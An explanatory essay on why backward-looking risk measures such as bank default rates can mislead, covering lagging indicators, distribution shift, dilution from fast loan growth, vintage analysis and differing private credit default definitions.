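# Measures of past performance that look sound until conditions change

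## What a measure of past outcomes assumes about the future

A backward-looking measure is a figure computed from outcomes already observed. Examples include a bank's default rate, which is the share of borrowers who have stopped paying, a refinery's accident count, and an AI model's test score. Banks, regulators and engineers use such figures to judge how risky something is now, and often to decide how much more of it to allow.

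A measure of past performance describes loans, plants or test questions whose outcomes are known. Using it to make decisions about ones whose outcomes aren't known yet assumes that the two groups are alike and that their circumstances will be too. Often this is true. When it isn't, the measure can look good for years while the risk grows, because it doesn't change until losses occur.

### Lagging and forward-looking indicators

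Bank supervisors have worked with this problem for a long time, and they distinguish two sorts of evidence. A lagging indicator gives after-the-fact evidence that a loan has gone wrong. A forward-looking indicator describes something that tends to drive later losses, such as the terms on which a bank is lending today. The FDIC's *Credit Management Information Systems* (2017) lists both for lenders. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures bank deposits in the United States and supervises many of the banks.) The main entries are these:

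| Indicator | Kind | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency ratio | Lagging | Loans with late payments |
| Charge-off rate | Lagging | Loans the bank has written off as losses |
| Nonaccrual loans | Lagging | Loans on which the bank no longer books interest as income |
| Restructured loans | Lagging | Loans whose terms the bank has changed, typically for a struggling borrower |
| Loan policy exceptions | Forward-looking | Loans that break the bank's own lending rules |
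| Underwriting trends | Forward-looking | Loan size against property value, and income against debt payments |
| Loan grade migration | Forward-looking | Loans moving between the bank's internal risk grades |
| Concentrations | Forward-looking | Large holdings in one industry, region or borrower, relative to capital |

The FDIC looked at the reporting systems of 24 banks, each with more than $10 billion in assets. It found that the systems typically tracked lagging measures well, but many covered forward-looking measures much less.

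Backward-looking and forward-looking measures are less distinct than the table makes them look. The FDIC includes the roll-rate report among its forward-looking tools, but the report uses only past delinquencies to calculate what share of borrowers who are 30 days late usually become 60 days late, and what share of those default. It is forward-looking because it concerns loans that are still on the books.

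The FDIC shows why the distinction matters with two imaginary banks in the same market. Both have low delinquencies and record-low write-offs. Bank A's president takes these figures as proof of quality, and the board lets her raise the limit on commercial property lending from 350% to 400% of the bank's capital and cut the reserve for bad loans. Bank B's president also reports that loans are slipping to lower passing grades and that speculation seems to be driving property prices. Her board adds to the reserve. Two years later the market softens. Bank A discovers that it had broken its own lending rules on a large scale, and its troubled loans more than double, to 80% of capital. Bank B's figures worsen too but stay within its limits. Because the banks are imaginary, the example explains the FDIC's advice but isn't evidence for it. In the same article, the FDIC also calls the lagging ratios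 "an integral part" of a bank's reporting.

Supervisors can make the same mistake as Bank A. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) called a rating system "inherently backward-looking" if it captures only conduct that has already done visible financial harm. He preferred tools such as the stress test, which estimates losses under a specified bad scenario. He was criticizing changes to bank ratings that the Fed's board had just adopted over his dissent.

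### The record as an average

To make the assumptions easier to see, we can write the loss rate of an exposure x under conditions c as r(x, c). An exposure is anything that could suffer or cause a loss, such as a pool of loans, a set of plants or the requests that a model answers. Conditions are the outside circumstances that affect the outcome, such as house prices or interest rates. For a pool of mortgages, r(x, c) might be the share that default in a year of falling house prices.

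A record that spans several years is an average of such rates:

recorded rate = Σ f(c) × r(x, c)

Here f(c) is the share of the recorded years in which conditions c occurred, and Σ means adding up over all the conditions. (Luck also moves the count in a small pool. The formula leaves that out.) The rate that matters for a decision has the same form:

future rate = Σ p(c) × r*(x*, c)

Now p(c) is the probability of conditions c in the period ahead, x* is the exposure in that period, and r* is how losses will then depend on exposure and conditions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) expresses a prediction model's average error in much the same way, as the expected error on each kind of input, averaged over the mix of inputs.

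The record is the right forecast if every part of the second formula matches its counterpart in the first. The forecast can go wrong in four ways.

Some outcomes may not be known yet. A loan that will default next spring counts as a good loan today. If only half of the eventual defaults have appeared, a pool with a true default rate of 2% has a recorded rate of 1%, so the record understates defaults even among loans already made.

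Conditions may occur in different proportions in the future than in the past, so that p(c) differs from f(c). For example, the same loans may respond to falling prices as they always would have, but prices may fall more often in the future than they did in the record.

The exposure may have changed from x to x*, as it did at Bank A. The bank kept quoting the performance of its whole loan book while adding loans with weaker terms.

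Finally, r itself may have changed. The same loans, in the same housing market, may default more often than they used to, perhaps because borrowers have become more willing to walk away from a house worth less than its mortgage. This is hard to distinguish from a change in the exposure. If a bank stops checking incomes but its files never recorded whether it checked them, loans that look identical in the files will default more often, and an analyst who has only those files will conclude that r has changed.

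Each forward-looking indicator supplies one of these missing pieces. Roll rates estimate the defaults still to come. Policy exceptions, underwriting trends and concentrations describe x*. A view on whether speculation is driving prices is a view about p(c). But none of them gives a loss rate on its own. To turn a finding such as "more loans now exceed 90% of the property's value" into a loss rate, a bank needs an estimate of r, which usually comes from older losses.

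### Ten years of rising prices

Suppose a pool of loans defaults at 2% a year when house prices rise and at 20% when they fall. Each year, prices have a 10% chance of falling, whatever happened the year before. Prices then rise for ten years in a row.

recorded rate = 1.0 × 2% + 0 × 20% = 2%

expected rate = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The expected rate is nearly double the recorded one, entirely because f(c) differs from p(c). The count of defaults is accurate and complete, and neither the loans nor their response to house prices has changed.

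A decade with no fall in prices has a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. A decade with exactly one fall is slightly more likely, at 39%, and gives a record of 3.8%, which is correct. In the remaining 26% of decades, prices fall at least twice and the record is too high, at 5.6% or more. The record is correct on average across all possible decades, but a lender sees only one and can't tell from that decade alone which kind it was.

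A longer run of good years wouldn't help, because the record would still include no years of falling prices. It would be 2% whatever the default rate in those years was. Suppose the lender relaxes its standards, and this has no effect on defaults while prices rise but doubles the default rate from 20% to 40% when they fall. The expected rate rises to 5.8%, but the record stays at 2%. American subprime mortgages before 2007 are the best-known case in which rising prices hid weaker lending in roughly this way.

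How much of the gap between 2% and 5.8% is due to weaker lending depends on which correction comes first. Correcting the record for conditions first raises the rate from 2% to 3.8%, and the weaker loans then add another 2 points. Correcting for the loans first, while prices are still rising every year, adds nothing, so the whole 3.8-point gap is attributed to conditions. The order matters because each cause increases the effect of the other. A lender that tests its new standards only against good years is in effect correcting for the loans first, and will find the new standards harmless.

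Banking rules deal with part of this problem. *Article 180 Requirements specific to PD estimation*, a provision of the European Union's bank capital rules as adopted in 2013, requires banks that estimate default probabilities for retail loans to use at least five years of observations from at least one source. A lender with data from ten rising years meets that requirement. Open Risk Manual's *Long-run Default Rate*, an entry in an online reference work, reproduces guidance that goes further, telling banks to check whether their history holds "a representative mix of good and bad years" and whether the business or legal environment has changed significantly. That is the right thing to check, but judging whether the mix is representative requires knowing how often bad years come. In the example that frequency is 10%, which the lender cannot learn from its own ten years.

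### Distribution shift

People who build predictive models call the same problem distribution shift, a difference between the data they used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, uses the term "dataset shift" and defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which is how often each combination of the two occurs.

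In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In the formula, the weights or the exposure change, but r does not. In concept shift, r itself changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives lending examples of both. Rising wages in a growing economy are a covariate shift, which may gradually make a model that rates borrowers by income less accurate. A sudden change in the economy or in loan policy is a concept shift. Outcomes that are not yet known are neither kind of shift, because the count is incomplete and the world may not have changed.

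Whether a sudden economic change counts as concept shift depends on which facts the data include, even though in the formula it is only a change of conditions. If the lender's data list the state of the housing market beside each loan, a fall in house prices changes the mix of inputs but not r, so it is covariate shift. If the data include only facts about the borrower and the loan, the same sort of borrower defaults at 2% one year and 20% the next, so the relation between input and outcome has changed, and the fall is concept shift. Cai and colleagues make the same point more generally, listing shifts in the distribution of unrecorded factors among the causes of a changed relation.

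The remedy for a drop in a model's accuracy depends on which kind of change caused it. Cai and colleagues work through an example in which a model predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on people in West Virginia, and it is right 70% of the time there but 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people the model already found hard to predict, in which case giving those people more weight in the West Virginia data could help. If instead people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states, the West Virginia data are misleading, and somebody has to collect new data in Maryland or find inputs that account for the difference.

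Any such diagnosis is also limited, because a model's performance on a kind of input can be compared only if that input occurs in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore confine the comparison to inputs common to both states. Our lender's data do not include falling prices, so it cannot make the comparison for them. The same limit applies to scores from tests of AI models. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, note that the link between test and use can fail when either the inputs or their relation to outcomes changes.

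### Why people rely on the record anyway

Despite these limitations, default rates and accident counts have advantages over the alternatives, and one is that people can check them. Two auditors with the same files and the same definition of default will arrive at the same rate. They may never agree on whether the chance of a fall in house prices is 10% or 3%, and next year's prices won't settle it, since a rise would be consistent with either figure.

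A measure that people can check is also hard to dispute, which matters a great deal when one side has the power to compel the other. In September 2026 two US bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on when they may call a bank's conduct "unsafe or unsound". From November 2026 the conduct must depart from accepted standards of prudence, and it must either have done material financial harm already or be likely to do so if it continues. Regulators can therefore act on a forecast, but they must show that the harm is likely, which they need not do once it has happened. Some commenters had told the agencies that a bank's policies and procedures could serve as leading indicators of financial risk. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link, and that the agencies' own experience as supervisors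 did not support it.

The rule's supporters have a point, since an examiner who may act on any suspicion about the future is hard to hold to account. Opponents replied that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent, and that the standard would leave out improbable but severe dangers. The falling market in the example is one such danger. Its chance is 10% in any one year and about 52% over seven years, so whether it counts as "likely" depends on how far ahead the examiner looks. One commenter raised this problem.

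The record also predicts well for as long as conditions persist, because the formula gives the same rate while c, r and the exposure stay the same. In the example, a forecaster who predicts 2% every year is exactly right nine years in ten. A colleague who predicts 3.8% is wrong every year, because no single year has that rate, although only the colleague predicts the right number of defaults over many years. An employer who grades them each year will usually prefer the first forecaster. If rising years tend to follow one another, which they do not in the example, the 2% forecast will be right for longer stretches.

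## Young loans and fast growth lower the default rate

Growth alone can make a lender's default rate understate its risk, even when conditions and the quality of its loans stay the same. New loans seldom default right away, so when a lender makes many of them, its number of loans rises long before its number of defaults does, and the default rate falls.

### How the risk of default changes with age

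The default hazard at a given age is the share of loans reaching that age that default within the next year. It usually starts near zero because the lender has just checked that the borrower can pay, and the borrower has just received the money. Investors in corporate bonds call the same pattern the ageing effect. GlobalCapital's *Moody's Predicts 9.5% Default Rate; CSFB Takes Issue, Again* explains that a company has plenty of cash when it issues a bond. The definition of a non-performing loan can add a further delay. If a loan counts as non-performing only once a payment is 90 days late, a borrower who owes monthly payments and never makes one will still take about four months to appear in the figures.

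The delay is often much longer than that. In *Does Faster Loan Growth Lead to Higher Loan Losses?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Keeton (1999) writes that even bad business loans don't usually run into trouble in their first year, and that most analysts thought problems could take as long as three years to show.

The hazard then rises as the cash runs out and as people lose jobs and firms lose customers. Eventually it falls again, because the borrowers most likely to default have already done so and the others owe less than they did.

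### The arithmetic of a growing lender

A lender's overall default rate is an average of these hazards, weighted by how many of its loans are at each age:

portfolio default rate = Σ w(a) × h(a)

Here h(a) is the hazard at age a, and w(a) is the share of the lender's loans at that age. Growth changes w(a) but not h(a).

Suppose loans last five years, nobody repays early, and the hazards (the chances that a loan defaults in each successive year) are 0, 2, 4, 3 and 1%. About 10% of each vintage, the loans made in the same period, eventually default. A lender that makes the same number of loans every year has a fifth of its loans at each age, so its annual default rate is the plain average of the hazards, 2.0%. This arithmetic ignores the few loans already lost to default, which makes almost no difference.

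Now take a lender that makes identical loans but doubles its lending every year, and then stops.

| Year of the loan's life | Hazard | Loans while lending doubles | Defaults | Loans in the year after lending stops | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 800 | 16 | 1,600 | 32 |
| 3 | 4% | 400 | 16 | 800 | 32 |
| 4 | 3% | 200 | 6 | 400 | 12 |
| 5 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 200 | 2 |
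| Total | | 3,100 | 39 | 3,000 | 78 |
| Default rate | | | 1.26% | | 2.6% |

The rate more than doubles when lending stops, although no loan has become worse and stopping causes no defaults. If the lender had doubled its lending once more, it would have had the same 78 defaults, but among 6,200 loans instead of 3,000, and its rate would have stayed at 1.26%. The rate reaches 3.3% in the second year after the stop, when the largest vintage enters its worst year, and then declines.

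Dilution can also hide worse loans. If the growing lender's loans were 50% more likely to default at every age, its default rate would be 1.89%, still lower than the steady lender's.

Doubling every year is extreme, though, and the effect is small at ordinary growth rates. With the same hazards, a lender growing by 10% a year would report a default rate of 1.93% instead of 2.0%, and one growing by 40% a year would report 1.69%. Dilution on this scale could hide a moderate decline in loan quality at a very fast-growing lender, but it could not make a dangerous loan book look excellent.

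### The junk-bond market of the 1980s

American high-yield bonds, or junk bonds, which are issued by companies with low credit ratings, are a real case of dilution. Helwege and Kleiman's *Understanding Aggregate Default Rates of High Yield Bonds* records that the amount outstanding grew from $30 billion in 1980 to nearly $250 billion by the mid-1990s. Early studies divided each year's defaults by the value of all the bonds then outstanding, and found low default rates. Rosengren's *Defaults of Original Issue High-Yield Convertible Bonds* (1992) pointed out that this understated the risk, because the market was growing fast and defaults accumulate as bonds age.

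Asquith, Mullins and Wolff (1989), in *Original Issue High Yield Bonds*, avoided the problem by grouping 741 bonds by year of issue and following each group. By the end of 1988, 34% of the bonds issued in 1977 and 1978 had defaulted. That figure covers about eleven years, while the earlier ones cover one year each, so the difference is smaller than it looks. It is equivalent to roughly 3.7% of the bonds that had not yet defaulted doing so each year.

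Helwege and Kleiman found that differences in credit quality accounted for much of the variation in the market's default rate. Age and the state of the economy also contributed, but age wasn't the main cause. GlobalCapital later reported that the investment bank CSFB thought the ageing effect had become less relevant for predicting defaults, while the rating agency Moody's continued to rely on it as one tool among many.

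### Vintage tables

A vintage table removes the effect of growth by comparing loans at equal ages. Each row follows one vintage, and each column gives the share of its loans that have defaulted by a certain age. If the lender in the example made its loans at the start of each year from 2021 to 2025, its table at the end of 2025 would be:

| Vintage | Loans made | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
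|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| 2022 | 200 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 9% | |
| 2023 | 400 | 0% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 2024 | 800 | 0% | 2% | | | |
| 2025 | 1,600 | 0% | | | | |

Every column is constant, which shows that loan quality hasn't changed, regardless of the portfolio rate. If the 2024 loans had been twice as risky, their entry after two years would be 4% instead of 2%, but the portfolio rate would have risen only to 1.77%, still below the steady lender's 2.0%.

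But if the 2025 loans were twice as risky, nothing in the table would change, because twice zero is zero. Those loans are more than half of everything the lender has outstanding. The faster a lender grows, the more of its money is in the vintages about which the table has least to tell. (Predictive models have a similar problem with recent cases whose outcomes arrive late.)

Analysts look for early signs of trouble in young loans. Tran, in *DPD, MOB Và Vintage Analysis*, a blog post on credit modelling, warns against calling a new group of loans safe when it is merely young, and recommends watching for borrowers who miss their first payment or fall 30 days behind within three months. These signs appear before defaults do, but as with roll rates, a forecast based on them is accurate only if late borrowers default as often as they did in older vintages.

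Another limit is that more data of the same sort would not separate the effects of vintage, age and calendar year, because a loan's vintage and age together determine the year. Loans made in 2022, for example, reach their third year in 2024. Suppose the hazard at any given age is a tenth higher for each vintage than for the one before. Each vintage may be a tenth riskier than the last. Or all the vintages may be equally good, with each calendar year a tenth worse for borrowers than the year before and the hazard rising less steeply with age than it seemed to. Both explanations fit every number in the table, but they call for different responses. Tighter lending rules would reverse a decline in loan quality but would not repair the economy. The same ambiguity arises with the American subprime vintages made before 2007.

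A single bad year is easier to recognise, because it raises defaults in all vintages at once. To separate steady trends, an analyst has to assume something the table doesn't show, for instance that calendar time affects borrowers only through unemployment and house prices, which can be measured.

### Does fast growth lead to higher losses at banks?

So far this section has assumed that the growing lender's loans are as good as anyone's, but fast growth may also bring in worse loans. A bank that expands quickly has to find new borrowers, often in places or industries where it has little experience, and it knows less about them than about its old customers. It may also lower its standards to attract them. Keeton adds that a bank can raise its profits in the short run by making more doubtful loans, because the losses on those loans take years to appear.

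His own test used quarterly data on business loans in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1982 to 1996, and controlled for local earnings growth. After an unexpected 1% rise in a state's loans, the delinquency rate first fell by 1% of its level, as dilution predicts. It began rising after a year, returned to its starting level after two, and peaked after about five at 1.8% above that level. After twelve years, it had almost returned to its starting level.

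Some of that rise comes from the loans ageing. But if the extra loans had been as good as the others, they would have gone bad equally often over their whole lives, and the dip and the later rise should roughly have cancelled out. Instead, the curve is below its starting level for two years and above it for about ten. This suggests that the extra loans were worse, although the estimate also includes the effect of any later weakening of the local economy that the lending caused.

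Data on individual banks show a similar delay. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016) studied 664 listed US banks with at least $2 billion in assets over some 40 years, and sorted them into four equal groups by their loan growth over three years. At the end of the growth period, the fastest-growing group's provisions, the money a bank sets aside each year for loan losses, were 0.381 percentage points lower as a share of loans than the slowest group's. Three years later they were 0.174 points higher. These differences are large, since the average provision was 0.68% of loans. In the three years after the growth period, the fast growers' shares also did worse than the slow growers' by more than twelve percentage points, after adjustment for the kind of company, so investors seem to have trusted the good early figures.

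Growth through mergers did not lead to the same poor loan performance. Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that the fast growers made the riskier loans themselves. They may be right, but a bank that buys another bank also gets loans that have already aged, and ageing alone would produce some of this difference. *Loan growth and riskiness of banks* (Foos, Norden and Weber, 2010) also found that provisions rose over the three years after loan growth, using data on more than 16,000 banks in 16 countries from 1997 to 2007.

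Other studies found little or no harm from fast growth. Kvisgaard and Vale (2018) studied Norwegian banks between 1996 and 2016 in *Lending growth, non-performing loans and loan losses*. They estimated that ten extra percentage points of lending growth raised the loan loss ratio three years later by about 0.001 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in most of their models, but far too small to matter to a bank. They caution that the period was calm for Norwegian banks. When they let the effect vary with the speed of growth, the estimate was much larger for banks growing moderately fast, but only for one of their three measures of bad loans.

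The data also left out most of the lenders that had prompted the question. Lending by a few new Norwegian banks specialising in unsecured consumer loans had grown by more than 40% a year since 2011. The analysis needed several years of history for each bank, so the sample included only two of these new banks.

The most direct evidence that growth can be harmless comes from Germany. *The winner's curse* (Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht, 2015) used supervisors' records on up to 2,361 banks from 1999 to 2013, a period without a national credit boom. Each extra percentage point of growth was followed by a write-off rate about 0.01 points lower the next year and 0.006 points lower the year after, against an average of 0.46%. Even very fast growth, two standard deviations above the mean for that type of bank, didn't generally raise write-offs. The researchers took this as a sign that most banks were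 monitoring their borrowers well.

Dilution may account for part of that result. Write-offs turned slightly higher in the third year after the growth, and the study did not follow banks beyond that year. Kvisgaard and Vale left out growth in the most recent two years because it enlarges the total by which losses are divided. They also cite a study of Spanish banks in which non-performing loans rose four years after the growth. However, when Kick and colleagues looked separately at each bank's three largest loan portfolios, write-offs remained lower or unchanged in all three years.

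Their results changed when they measured growth against each bank's own long-run trend. When loan growth was ten points above trend, write-offs were about 0.25 points higher the following year and stayed higher for the next two. Dilution can't explain this, because it lowers the rate. A bank that has always grown quickly may know what it is doing, while one that suddenly speeds up seems more likely to have misjudged its borrowers.

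The reason for the growth matters too. Keeton argues that if companies turn to banks because borrowing in the bond market has become expensive, banks can lend more while being choosier, and losses should fall. Surveys of US loan officers offer some support. Between 1967 and 1983, banks tended to tighten their standards after lending sped up, whereas in the 1990s growth tended to follow an easing of standards. The Dallas Fed's *Is the Southwest Lending Boom Too Much of a Good Thing?* similarly blamed the region's 1980s bank failures on a steep decline in lending standards rather than on growth itself.

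### Bank loans to nonbank lenders

Since the financial crisis of 2008–2009, US banks' fastest-growing type of lending has been loans to financial firms that don't take deposits, such as mortgage companies and private credit funds. These loans grew by 22.7% a year from 2010 to 2025, to $1.4 trillion, according to the FDIC's *Risk Review* (2026). At banks with more than $250 billion in assets, they rose from 1.2% to 15.6% of all loans. Part of the 35.2% growth in 2025 came from banks moving existing loans into the category after a change in reporting rules.

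At the end of 2025, only 0.15% of these loans were at least 30 days late or had stopped earning interest on the bank's books, compared with 1.39% of ordinary business loans. Growth probably explains little of that gap. With the hazards of the earlier example, growth of 22.7% a year would lower a default rate only from 2.0% to about 1.8%, but the rate for ordinary business loans is nine times the rate for these loans. The FDIC attributes the low rate to how banks structure the loans, which are mostly short-term credit lines backed by collateral worth more than the bank lends against it. It also warns that in a downturn these borrowers might draw on their credit lines all at once, and that forced sales could reduce the value of the collateral. The late-payment figures don't yet show how serious either danger is, because larger banks have had to report them separately for these loans only since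 2024, and the US economy grew in both 2024 and 2025.

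## Losses recorded late or under another name

A default rate includes only recorded defaults, and lenders can often postpone recording one by changing a loan's terms before the borrower misses a payment. Private credit funds, which borrow from US banks and lend to companies, have done this increasingly often. Estimates of the default rate among their borrowers in 2025 and 2026 ranged from below 2% to above 9%, partly because the firms that compile them define default differently.

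### From trouble to a recorded default

Suppose a company worth $200 million borrows $100 million for three years at 10% interest, and its earnings then fall. It may first breach a covenant, a condition in the loan contract such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. The lender can treat the breach as a default or waive the condition.

If the company then runs short of cash for interest, the lender can agree to payment in kind, which adds the unpaid interest to the debt. If the lender adds all of the interest, the company owes $133.1 million after three years and hasn't missed a payment. The company can't repay that much, so the lender extends the loan. If the company still doesn't recover, the lender may agree to a distressed exchange, a change of terms that spares the borrower a missed payment and costs the lender money. For example, the lender might take shares in place of part of the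 debt. The company misses a payment only when the concessions stop or prove too small, and another 90 days may pass before the loan counts as non-performing.

Rules for banks limit these delays. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) summarises the European Banking Authority's guidelines, under which a bank must record a default when a payment is more than 90 days late, when the borrower goes bankrupt or seems unlikely to pay, or when a distressed restructuring lowers the present value of the loan's future payments by at least 1%. Kenley and Shields (2026) explain in *What Rising NPLs Signal for Credit Risk Management* that US banks similarly count a loan as non-performing once it is 90 days late or they no longer expect full payment.

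The 1% test catches a lender that forgives part of the debt, but it would miss the payment in kind in the example if the bank discounts future payments at the loan's own 10% rate. At that rate, $133.1 million due in three years is worth exactly $100 million today. The bank would then record a default only if it judged that the company was unlikely to pay.

Managers of private credit funds have reasons to avoid declaring a default. ABF Journal's *The PIK Divide* explains that a default would force a formal restructuring and reveal losses on loans that the fund still values at close to the full amount. At some funds, those values also affect the manager's pay. But a lender may postpone a default because it expects the borrower to recover, and defenders of private credit argue that this flexibility makes the loans safer.

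### Default rates with different definitions

US private credit totals more than $1 trillion, most of it lent to mid-sized businesses. *Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers* (2026) notes that there is no comprehensive public database of defaults on these loans, so every published default rate is based on one compiler's sample of loans.

The definition of default can triple the default rate reported for private credit. Hamilton's *Lend, extend, and then*, an article for Moody's Asset Management Research, puts a proxy default rate at 1.6% without distressed exchanges and 4.7% with them. With Intelligence's *All Eyes On Europe As Cracks Emerge In Private Credit* gives a similar gap. Its headline rate is below 2%, but the rate approaches 5% for the first nine months of 2025 when it includes selective defaults (in which a borrower fails to meet only some of its debts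 as agreed) and similar restructurings.

The rating agency Fitch uses one of the broadest definitions of default. Its rate includes bankruptcies, deferred interest and loans that lenders extended because the borrower was under stress, according to Axios' *Signs of distress are showing up in private credit* (2026). Bloomberg's *Private Credit Default Rate Stays at 5.2% in August* (2025) lists nine default events for that month: five deferrals of interest, two out-of-court restructurings and two extensions. Funds Society lists eleven for February 2026: seven new payment-in-kind arrangements, three extensions and one missed payment. Only one of these 20 events was recorded as a missed payment.

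KBRA, another rating agency, recorded just one payment default among the 2,287 mid-sized borrowers in its sample in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Defaults set to rise as mid-market faces “force of reckoning”* (2025). KBRA's broader measure also counts borrowers that would probably be in default without significant help from lenders or owners, according to its quarterly review, *Private Credit*. By that measure, 2.1% of the debt was in trouble that quarter.

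Other compilers draw the line elsewhere. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey counts breached covenants as well as missed payments, as Noto (2026) reports in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*. Lincoln International, a firm that values private loans, publishes what it calls a shadow default rate. Fortune (2026) describes this as the share of companies whose lenders added payment in kind partway through the loan. Gilmore (2026), in *Defaults rise as credit quality weakens in Q1 2026*, gives the rate of the agency Morningstar DBRS, and Tracy (2026), in *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2% in 2025, Fitch says*, describes a second Fitch rate for 302 mostly smaller companies. Their readings for 2025 and 2026 include:

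| Compiler | What counts | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houlihan Lokey, by value of loans | Missed payments and breached covenants | 1.5% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Houlihan Lokey, by number | The same | 3.7% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| KBRA, by number | Payment defaults, and borrowers that would probably default without help | 3.1% | First quarter of 2026 |
| Morningstar DBRS, by number | Defaults, including distressed exchanges | 4% | Year to the first quarter of 2026 |
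| Fitch, main rate | Bankruptcies, deferred interest and stressed extensions | 6.3% | Reported in September 2026 |
| Lincoln International | Companies with payment in kind added after the loan was made | 6.4% | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Fitch, smaller companies | Bankruptcies and distressed exchanges | 9.2% | 2025 |

The definition explains only part of the spread. Houlihan Lokey's rate is higher by number than by value because small borrowers default more often, and the same tendency probably helps explain Fitch's 9.2%. Lincoln's figure still counts a company in 2025 if its lender added payment in kind in 2023 and the arrangement continues, so it isn't an annual rate. Fitch's main rate covers events within twelve months.

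Even the direction of change can depend on how default is defined. Houlihan Lokey's default rate by value nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, from 0.8%, but about 98% of the increase came from breached covenants. A managing director at the bank told Noto that such a breach often ends in a waiver or amendment rather than a loss. In the same quarter, the law firm Proskauer (2026) reported that its index had fallen from 2.51% to 2.41%, although defaults over the previous twelve months had risen.

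It is safer to compare each rate with its own past. Proskauer's index was higher than the 1.84% that Proskauer (2026) gives for a year earlier. Morningstar DBRS's rate rose from 2.8% to 4% over a year. Fitch's main rate was 5.2% in August 2025 and 6% in the year to April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Private Credit Defaults Hit New Record of 6% in April* (2026). It later reached 6.3%, according to bangkokbiznews' *Private Credit 'เบี้ยวหนี้' ทำสถิติใหม่ ผิดนัดชำระในสหรัฐพุ่งแตะ 6.3%* (2026). All three samples changed over the year, but they differ from one another and use different definitions, so an increase in all three rates is fairly good evidence that borrowers were under more strain.

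There is also good news about the typical borrower. *Private Credit Q1 2026 Quarterly Update* (2026), from the industry association ACC, reports that median earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation rose by 7.3% over the year. Houlihan Lokey (2026) found that more than two-thirds of borrowers had increased both revenue and earnings in the second quarter. Lenders can't produce such growth by rewriting loan contracts. But medians are a poor guide to the weakest companies, which are the ones that default. Among Houlihan Lokey's borrowers with annual earnings of $10–20 million, 18% had lost more than a quarter of their earnings since they took out their loans.

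### Payment in kind and reported loan values

A growing company may arrange payment in kind from the start so that it can invest its cash, so the practice isn't always a sign of trouble. According to ABF Journal, a 2025 study by Rintamäki and Steffen found that the bad outcomes came from payment in kind that borrowers used after the loan was made, and that such use predicted lasting deterioration rather than recovery. In Lincoln's data for late 2025, 11% of companies had some payment in kind, and in 58% of those cases the lender had added it later. Multiplying the two gives the shadow default rate of 6.4%, up from 2.5% four years earlier.

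Business development companies give a fuller picture of the trend because these funds, which lend to mid-sized firms, must publish their holdings. *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?* (Fillat, Shen and Wang, 2026) used filings from 168 of them and found that the share of loans with payment in kind rose from about 6% in early 2022 to about 10% in early 2026. These figures count only loans whose borrowers were actually adding interest to their debt, not loans with an unused option to do so. The share rose in nearly every industry, which fits higher interest rates as the cause, since most of these loans have floating rates.

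Over the same period, the funds valued their loans on average at close to the full amount. Most of the loans have no liquid market, so these values rely heavily on the funds' own models and judgement. But the funds' shares fell about 20% relative to the S&P 500 between early 2025 and mid-2026, which Fillat and colleagues attribute largely to worries that AI could hurt some borrowers' businesses. They also found that funds reporting lower loan values tended to have worse share returns in the next quarter, so the reported values contain some useful information. Their data cover only about a fifth of private credit, according to Axios, and funds that publish less may lend differently.

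A loan can have unpaid interest and still be worth its full amount if the company is worth enough to cover the debt. In the earlier example, $133.1 million of debt is safe while the company is worth $200 million, but not if its value falls to $120 million. ABF Journal cites Lincoln's figures for loans to which lenders had added payment in kind, where debt rose from 49% of the company's value when the loan was made to 86% by early 2025. Three years of fully deferred interest at 10% would raise the debt from 49% to only about 65% if the company's value stayed the same. Unless the deferrals were unusually long or costly, the companies must also have lost value. At 86%, the companies' estimated value still covers the debt, but by a much smaller margin.

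### What happens after a distressed restructuring

Whether an exchange should count as a default depends partly on what happens next. Hamilton followed 1,173 companies in Moody's database that had a "soft" credit event, such as a distressed restructuring, a forced change of terms or an impairment, between 1979 and 2026. About one in four later had a hard default, meaning a missed payment, a bankruptcy or something similar. More than one in three had either a hard default or another distressed event. The remaining two-thirds or so had neither within a decade.

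More than 70% of the eventual hard defaults happened within two years of the soft event, and from the fifth year on the cumulative share rose by less than half a percentage point a year.

We can use these results to interpret the two proxy rates. Out of every 1,000 private credit borrowers, 16 had a hard default and 31 had a distressed exchange. If a quarter of the 31 later default outright, that adds about 8 hard defaults, for a total of about 24. The lower rate, which counts only the first 16, therefore misses about a third of the eventual hard defaults. The higher rate, which counts all 47 borrowers, would be nearly twice too high as a forecast of hard defaults. The lenders to the other 23 borrowers still lose money, because a distressed exchange by definition imposes a loss.

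This calculation assumes that private credit borrowers will do as well as the companies in Moody's database, which span the whole corporate market and several decades. Morningstar's *Private credit defaults accelerating, led by distressed exchanges* is less encouraging. It reports that Morningstar DBRS describes deferrals of all cash interest late in a borrower's distress as "rarely effective" at preventing default. Hamilton's group also includes milder events, which may explain some of the disagreement.

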